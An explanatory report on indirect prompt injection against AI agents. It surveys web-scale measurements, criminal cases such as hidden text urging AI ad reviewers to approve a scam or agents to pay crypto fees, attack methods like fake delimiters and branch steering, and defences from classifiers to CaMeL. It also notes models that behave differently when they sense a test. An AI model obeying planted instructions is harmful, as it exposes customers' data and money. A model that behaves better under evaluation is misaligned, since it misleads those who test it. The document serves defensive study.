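Several groups have searched public web pages to find out what injections people other than researchers are attempting. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials or articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them by hand, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight of every million pages searched.

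In April 2026, Google reported its own search of Common Crawl. It looked for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. Unit 42 instead used telemetry, the data that a security company collects through its products and monitoring, as did the security company Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

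| Search | Pages examined | Amount found | Main aims reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion, from October 2025 | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages | Disrupting AI systems, protecting content, detecting bots |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion | No total; malicious injections rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | Pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, deterring AI agents |
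| Unit 42 | Company telemetry, size not stated | Percentages only | Irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%), getting past AI content checks (9.5%) |
| Forcepoint | Company telemetry, size not stated | 10 selected examples | Fraud, file deletion, theft of API keys, blocking AI use |

Only the first search gives a rate for the web as a whole. Google's 32% figure shows that cases increased, but without the starting number, the increase could be a few dozen cases or many thousands. Unit 42's percentages describe the pages its systems flagged, so they may overrepresent malicious sites.

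Website operators planted about 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, and only 1.8% came from comments or other user posts. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser does not display. Those injections would not reach an assistant that receives only the page's text.

To study the injections' aims, the researchers added cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. About 58% tried to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Roughly a quarter tried to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and a fifth tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Some had more than one aim. Only 13 tried to steal data, and 157 contained destructive commands or something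 similar. These types matter to the shop despite being rare, because they mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to customer data and transactions.

Prompt injections can also come from large companies. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. Alibaba Cloud said it would stop. Blocking known criminal sites would therefore not protect an agent from injections on a legitimate company's service.

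### How capable the injections were

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 at random, each from a different page, and gave the pages to 13 models in four formats to summarise, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of plain-text runs, rising to 8% for small models. The rate was 1.1% when models received the page's code, which can reveal that text is hidden. However, about a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly because the pages were too long for some models, so the lower rate partly reflects failures to answer. In six runs, a model recognised the instruction as malicious but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the test does not show how often a complete agent would take a harmful action.

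Most of the planted text was crude. In the combined collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common was a request for random numbers. Google found few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. One apparent theft was a website author's experiment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw shared templates on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues' results weaken that inference, since ordinary site owners also copy one another's wording.

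The searches would also have missed some of the most capable attacks. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all began by looking for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The EchoLeak email did not mention AI, so similar text on a web page could have escaped all three searches. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and give ordinary crawlers a clean page. The results are therefore a minimum count of obvious injections on public pages, and do not measure how many arrive by email, the shop's most exposed route.

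### Signs of criminal use

Some of the pages were clearly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, to get AI ad reviewers to approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad-review system.

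Other pages sought money directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes an example from Forcepoint that contained full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 had already reported a page with the same amount and payment service, so the two companies may have found the same attempt, and adding their examples together could count it twice.

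*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) covers another case, found by the security company Zscaler. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* gives the details. A website offered a fake Python software package and used search-engine tricks to attract developers. Hidden text gave visiting AI agents step-by-step instructions for paying a small "licence fee" in cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a payment tool, four of 26 models made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the fee on the page, so there is no evidence that a real agent paid. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories for similar sites.

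*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Such tools could let people without the skill to write these attacks carry them out.

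## Choosing defences that make the model harder to hijack

A stranger's email does harm only if the model treats part of it as an instruction. Model developers can make this less likely by training the model to rank instructions by source and by training it on examples of injected text. The company that builds the application can mark untrusted text and run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. None of these defences limits what a hijacked assistant can do, which depends on its tools and permissions.

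### Training a model to rank instructions

Vendors teach a model how they rank sources of instructions by training it on conversations in which two sources disagree. For example, the system prompt might cap refunds at £50 while a customer insists that a manager has approved £80, and the training rewards the model for keeping to the cap. The training also needs conversations in which the system prompt allows what the customer asks for, because a model that saw only conflicts would learn to refuse too often.

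Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of direct injections. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol withstood about 99.95%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Both figures are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, and neither measures the chance of a breach in a working product.

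The ranking works only if the application tells the model where each piece of text came from. Providers' APIs usually have separate places for the system prompt, the user's messages and tool results. If the shop's code pastes support emails into user messages, a stranger's email gains a user's authority. Passing the emails as tool results gives them the lowest rank. This doesn't prove who sent an email, but it should help against one that poses as a note from staff.

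Training costs the shop nothing directly, but the shop has to accept whatever changes the provider makes. A newer model may be weaker in some respects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks fall. The shop should therefore repeat its injection tests before each upgrade.

### Training on injected examples

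Developers can also train a model on attacks, as Google DeepMind (2025) did for Gemini 2.5. According to SecurityBrief, an automated attacker wrote injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and the researchers fine-tuned Gemini to ignore the planted instructions and complete the user's original request. Google DeepMind reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks but warned that no model is completely immune.

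Tree of Attacks with Pruning is an attack method that requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings. A program writes several injections, tries them on the model, discards the weak ones and develops the promising ones until one succeeds. SecurityWeek reports that this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario. Gemini 2.5 was clearly harder to hijack, but the attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time.

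OpenAI also trains its attacker, a model called GPT-Red that is rewarded for finding successful attacks, and uses those attacks to train the models it sells. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the share of attempts that models resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, which cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and the test, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular, and tests with other people's attacks are a better guide.

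### Marking untrusted text

The shop can also mark the emails itself. The simplest way is to put a marker before and after each email and state in the system prompt that everything between the markers is only material to read. An attacker who knows the closing marker can type it within an email and follow it with text that looks like the developer's. Generating a new random marker for every request makes this much harder. The application can also change the text throughout the email, for example by inserting an unusual character between words, so that no part of it looks like ordinary instructions.

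Marking adds tokens to every request, and heavy alteration can make an email harder for the model to understand. The main weakness of marking is that the model can still ignore the marks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which many attackers imitated the formatting that separates one source from another. When the researchers reran successful attacks on a range of models, those using fake syntax and delimiters worked about 30% of the time, making them one of the three most transferable strategies. A random marker prevents an exact copy, but a model might still accept a rough imitation.

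Reminders have the same weakness. Google lists "security thought reinforcement" among Gemini's defences, which surrounds content with instructions to keep to the user's task. But in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, Google says that system prompts alone cannot solve prompt injection. Marking takes little effort, so the shop should use it, but should not give the assistant a riskier tool because of it.

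### Screening with classifiers

An input classifier checks each email before the model reads it and flags text that looks like an injection. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's input classifier through careful wording. An output classifier checks the model's reply or requested action. Its advantage is that it can ignore the attacker's wording and examine the result, such as an email that contains one customer's order record but is addressed to someone else.

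Every classifier makes mistakes, and it can wrongly flag more genuine messages than there are attacks. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails in a night, two of them malicious, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine emails. It will flag about ten genuine emails and usually both malicious ones. Unless someone reads the flagged emails, about ten customers will be left waiting for an answer. A less sensitive setting would flag fewer genuine emails but let more attacks through. Each check also adds delay and cost.

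Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced this trade-off with classifiers that block risky cybersecurity and biology requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes the protection as equally robust, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. These classifiers target misuse rather than injection, but a shop that screens its inbox faces the same trade-off.

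### What 464 attackers achieved

The competition gives more detail on how well models resist human attackers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran it over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. The UK's AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored it, and employees of some of those developers helped write the paper. Contestants saw only anonymised model names, so they could not easily favour one company's model over another's.

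Each scenario began with a user asking an agent to do an ordinary task. The contestant wrote part of one outside source that the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the contestant's text had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a separate judge scored the reply.

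The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Only 0.5% of contestants' attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but they found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. The share of attempts tells a company how often a random attack will work, but the share of scenarios is more relevant if it is worried about one persistent attacker.

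Attackers have little need to hide an attack on the shop's support assistant at night, when nobody is watching it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those attempts also met the conditions on the reply, including hiding the attack. For the unattended assistant, 16% is the more relevant figure. However, contestants knew the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger emailing the shop would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is fair given how much the contestants knew, but an unattended assistant could still be hijacked more often than the headline figures suggest.

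General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Across the 13 models, scores on a test of difficult science questions had only a weak correlation with attack success (r = −0.31), which was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more.

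Keeping the choice of model secret would not help the shop much either. Of the 2,679 successful attacks that the researchers reran, 44 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. On each of the other models, these 44 worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the shop uses could therefore develop an email against the most resistant model and have a good chance with the others. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

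### Reading the figures for repeated attempts

Gray Swan and its partners have since built a benchmark from later attacks, and developers report their results on it in their system cards. The version used in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

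An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts, independent attempts would give a chance of at least one success of

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.002 and k = 15, this is 3.0%, 1.5 times the figure Anthropic reported. Rounding does not explain the gap, since even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The prediction is also too high for other models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 below come from an older Gray Swan benchmark, covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

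| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula predicts too high a success rate because scenarios differ in difficulty. If the model never fails in 98 out of 100 scenarios, and each attempt in the other two has a 10% chance of success, the average chance per attempt is 0.2%. After 15 attempts, an attacker has a 79% chance of having broken each weak scenario, but the average over all 100 is 1.6%, and it can never exceed 2% however long the attacker keeps trying. Whenever the chance varies between scenarios, the average is lower than the formula predicts.

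This offers the shop limited reassurance because the shop is a single application. If it resembles one of the two weak scenarios, its risk after 15 emails is 79%, not 1.6%. The earlier estimate that 300 emails would give a stranger a 95% chance of success could also be wrong for this shop. It would be too high if the shop's assistant was never hijacked by that kind of email, and too low if the stranger learned from each reply.

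Benchmarks with the same name can also contain different attacks. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from two rounds of Gray Swan's competition. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% on that set but 20.0% in Anthropic's test, so Astra's 8.5% and Claude Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that Astra is about four times as easy to attack.

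Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) gives a rate of 0.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon but no rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google has initially offered only to selected cyber defenders. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, and 0.7% would be ordinary for one attempt but excellent for 15. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz calls the model's resistance to injection "world class" but complains that the meaning of many scores in Google's safety report is unclear.

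### What zero successes in 129 scenarios means

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 against attackers who refine their attacks. It used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, to test coding and computer use, in which the model works with a screen, mouse and keyboard. For browser use, it collected attacks by professional testers in 129 environments that it had kept out of training. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

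| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

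The computer-use row shows that risk can vary widely between scenarios. Shade succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If the risk had been the same in every scenario, it would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which inspect tool results and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. How much they helped depended on the model. In the coding test, they cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate hardly changed (0.45% to 0.41%), and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

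The browser test used a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past both the probes on the way in and the classifier on the way out. Without safeguards, attackers broke 81 of the 129 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8 and 71 with Claude Mythos 5. With auto mode on, they broke one with Opus 4.8 and none with Mythos 5, so the zero is mostly due to these layers. A shop that calls a Claude model from its own application may not get the same protection, because Anthropic describes auto mode as a feature of its own products.

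Even with a perfect score on all 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If each scenario had an independent chance q of being broken, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)^129, which falls to 5% when q is about 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives about the same answer. Dividing 3 by the 1,290 individual attempts would give 0.23%, but that would be wrong because the ten attempts on each scenario are not independent.

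The bound also applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Auto mode has failed elsewhere. Willison reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool and says the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode even blocked the agent's attempt to stop the malicious program.

Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 flagged possible tests in their output more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that is more careful during tests would score better than it deserves.

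### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr and colleagues challenged most of the evidence for defences of this kind. Researchers had typically tested new defences on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker sees the defence and then looks for a way around it. The paper showed that stronger, adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some with reported attack success rates of zero.

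For example, suppose the shop trains a classifier on 1,000 known injections and it catches all of them. The stranger only needs to find a new one that it misses, and he can tell from each unanswered email that his last version failed. The classifier's score on the known injections is almost no help in predicting how long this would take him. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* makes the similar point that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

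Developers have since changed their tests. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum, and now reports results for attackers that adapt. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason and relies on GPT-Red, which can generate new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to run new competitions every quarter to keep their scenarios and attacks current.

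These changes only partly address the objection. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade had developed its attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran Shade on Claude Opus 5 with the same scenarios. An attacker who had practised on Claude Opus 5 itself might do better. The external benchmark is also a fixed collection, although it began with people who were adapting their attacks. When the system card came out, Anthropic was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders to attack the new model directly.

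In other respects the tests are harsher than real life. Anthropic notes that its test attackers optimise directly against the scenarios and get many attempts, while real attackers don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. That risk exists only if somebody is checking for attacks. If a shop never reviews its support inbox, a stranger can keep trying almost as freely as a test attacker.

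### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts that view with Claude Opus 5's browser result. Without safeguards, the share of browser-based injection attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.70% with Claude Opus 5. Models have improved since OpenAI's statement, and the view that current ones are defenceless is out of date.

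But a low rate does not refute OpenAI's claim, which was about a complete solution. Claude Opus 5 on its own still failed in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios. Google says that "no detector catches every injection attempt", so it adds fixed rules on which links Gemini may open. The 2026 results are good evidence that developers can make hijacking rare, at least against the attacks tested, but they give little reason to expect that it will become impossible.

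How rare successful attacks need to be depends on what the attacker gains. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and 0.2% of them work. Two successful attacks on the refund tool would cost the shop at most £100, which is less than paying someone to check emails for a day. The same number of attacks on the order-lookup tool could expose thousands of customers' addresses if the tool returns records in bulk. The shop could reasonably let a well-defended model decide on small refunds, but its code should control which orders the model can look up.

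## Limiting what a hijacked application can do

Even the most resistant models occasionally follow planted instructions, so the shop should assume that an email will eventually hijack its assistant. The shop can limit the assistant's tools, its access to data and the actions the application will carry out. These limits work whether or not the model recognises the attack.

### Reducing access

An attacker cannot misuse a tool that the assistant doesn't have. The assistant doesn't need the refund tool to answer delivery questions at night, so the application should not offer the model that tool during those hours.

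The shop can also restrict what its remaining tools can do. The order-lookup tool currently searches the database with the shop's own access, but in the chat its code should return only the logged-in customer's orders. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a public chatbot that lacked this check and gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. Its order numbers followed a predictable pattern and it did not limit requests, so an attacker could try one number after another.

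Limiting the assistant to the user's own access rights protects other customers, but not the user herself. If the kettle customer's question brings up a help page that an attacker has altered, the planted text can still cause the assistant to retrieve her address and orders. This limit also doesn't help with the support inbox, where nobody has logged in.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

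Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one prevents the theft. At night, the shop's assistant has all three through its access to order records, strangers' emails and the email tool. It also has all three in the chat, where an altered help page could supply the untrusted content. Removing the email tool from the chat would not be enough, because an image link in a reply can also send data out.

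The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it doesn't cover an undeserved refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. It needs human approval or another reliable form of validation.

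The shop could remove any one property from the inbox assistant. Without A, the assistant could read only emails from trusted senders, which defeats the purpose of a support address. Without B, it could answer general questions but not look up orders or issue refunds. Without C, it could look up orders and draft replies, but staff would have to send them. The shop can remove B for questions about delivery times and C for complaints.

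The chat also has all three properties, since the shop cannot trust everything customers type. Here, code can do the validation. Before paying, the refund function can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the courier has delivered it, and that total refunds on it stay within £50.

An agent that follows the rule can still do harm. Suppose a stranger emails the shop from a customer's forged address and includes a link to a fake returns site. Even with no access to private data, the assistant might repeat the link in its reply, which the customer would receive from the shop's genuine address. Meta warns that the rule does not deal with spam, an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then disable communication before it opens private data. Any planted text stays in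 the context, however, so the agent must not regain communication later in the session.

### Separating planning from reading

Removing a capability also prevents the application from doing some useful work. Another approach keeps all three capabilities but prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the application takes. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as "summary 1", without receiving their contents.

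Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) develops this idea. Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the assistant to reply to the latest email with the details of the order it mentions. Based on the descriptions by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

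1. The privileged model reads only the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the order number, looks up the order and sends the details to the email's sender.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the email's text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an order number. Planted instructions can change that number, but they cannot add a step to the program.
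4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and its permitted readers. The order number has an untrusted source, and only the customer and the shop may read the order record. Values derived from others inherit their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function written in advance checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose the man who wants the kettle customer's address sends the email and quotes her order number. He doesn't need to plant an instruction, because the program will look up the order and reply to him. Willison's two-model design alone would send him her details. CaMeL would block the reply in step 5 because he is not a permitted reader of her record.

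CaMeL's protection depends on correct policies, which someone has to write and maintain. Willison considers this a serious burden, especially if it falls on ordinary users. CaMeL also trusts whoever makes the request, so in the customer chat it could protect a customer from planted text but not the shop from a dishonest customer.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of the benchmark's injections and completes a comparable share of ordinary tasks.

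Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found a larger drop in completed tasks. They tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that rewrote its injections according to how often earlier versions had succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Two other designs, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Progent restricts tool calls to those that seem necessary for the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it traces back to the user. Some of the same researchers created ROPE, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

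CaMeL works least well when the right action depends on the content of the untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to complete everything on an online to-do list, a planner that cannot read the list can't choose which tools to use. These tasks are also the easiest to exploit. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, Ma and colleagues found that a standard injection succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precisely specified kinds of task. The shop's overnight job of dealing with whatever arrives in the inbox is this open-ended kind of task.

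AgentDojo's fixed attacks may also have become too easy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that, in tests of CaMeL and a newer design, every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the policy checks turned off. A perfect score on those attacks is therefore weak evidence that the checks work.

### FIDES and the choice of design

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data and checks policies, but its planner chooses each step as it goes instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. The planner reads trusted results directly and keeps untrusted ones hidden. If the next step depends on hidden text, a quarantined model can answer a question about the text with yes or no, or with one item from a fixed list. At the shop, the question might be whether an email concerns a damaged item. Planted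 text could make the answer wrong, but it can't pass a new instruction to the planner through a yes or no.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. None succeeded against either agent with the checks on, but the checks also reduced the number of tasks completed. Averaged over the four simulated settings, with no attack under way, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them, recovering only a small part of the loss. Its lead over the ordinary agent doubled from 8 to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model, so current models might lose fewer tasks. The tests did not include the restricted yes-or-no answers, which might recover some of the open-ended tasks.

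A shop whose application has a narrow purpose may not need such a general system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six simpler or related designs. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What an attacker's text can still do |
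|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks an action from a fixed list and never reads the result | Cause the wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before reading an email | Change the content of a planned reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call sorts each email, and code acts on the categories | Put its own email in the wrong category |
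| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Alter the values passed to a tool |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Alter values, unless a policy blocks the call |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the customer's message before the model writes the answer | Affect which information the application looks up |

For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. Their example assumes that the company controls the documents the chatbot retrieves. The shop cannot fully rely on that assumption, because an outside plugin copies its help pages.

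Researchers have since found gaps in CaMeL and tried to close them. Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that examines every path through a plan before the first tool runs. For example, the program could reject any plan that might issue a refund before checking who owns the order. It would then show the planner the faulty path so that the planner can correct the plan. The program approximates how loops behave, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

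Connecting several protected agents can create a new weakness. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, all using CaMeL. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database then made the messaging agent email job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix passes untrusted data through a separate channel. On their benchmark, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The 0.2% average understates the risk to a company whose agents have this weakness, because an attacker can target it.

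An attacker may also exploit a choice already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. If the shop's plan is to refund damaged goods and otherwise send a help page, a false claim of damage leads to the refund without adding a step to the plan.

### Treating the model's output as untrusted

A hijacked model can also do damage if other software trusts the text it writes. In their August 2026 study, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian show how this leads to familiar web attacks. The model gives an attacker a new way to reach a flaw that usually already exists.

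Parameterised queries keep a customer's search term from becoming part of a database command, but they offer little protection if the model writes the command itself. An attacker can ask in plain English for the whole customer table, and the model may write valid SQL that retrieves it. The safest lookup tool runs a query that the shop's developers wrote and takes the customer's identity from her session. If staff need a tool that writes its own queries, the shop should give it a read-only database account, limit it to certain tables and reject any command that does more than read data before the database runs it.

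A reply can also contain a script. In one case, a prompt made DeepSeek's chatbot decode a disguised string into code that could read the user's login token, and the chat page ran that code. If the shop saves chats for staff to review, such a script could run later in an employee's browser. The page should therefore encode every reply so that the browser displays any code as text.

Image links need a separate check because they can leak data without any script. The shop's assistant does not need to show outside images, so the page can refuse to load them. If the shop allows images from some sites, it should make sure that none of those sites will fetch an outside address on request, since EchoLeak used such a service to get data out. For ordinary links, the model can choose a help page by number and the code can insert the address.

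Tools that fetch web addresses can reach places the attacker cannot. To test this, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a ticket website with private administration pages that accepted requests only from the site's own server. The site's AI assistant ran on that server and could fetch any address. At least some direct attacks worked on five of the seven models tested, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them.

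Adding a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt stopped every direct attack, but an instruction hidden in a concert review still worked in all ten trials with Llama 3.3 70B. Without the list, it had worked in six. Ten trials in one conversation are too few to establish that the list made the model more vulnerable. A check in the tool's code would have blocked this attack, because the model could then supply only an event number and the code would build the address.

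### Human approval, automated checks and sandboxes

Having staff approve a powerful assistant's actions can be slow and may not keep it safe. If the shop receives 1,000 emails in a night and a member of staff spends 30 seconds checking each reply, the checks take more than eight hours. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters. They don't measure how often this happens, so the shop can't assume that approval catches any particular share of attacks.

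Human approval works better when the assistant asks for it rarely and the reviewer sees facts that don't come from the model. A reviewer deciding a disputed refund should see the order, the customer's photo and previous refunds directly from the shop's records, because a hijacked model could write a persuasive summary of a false claim.

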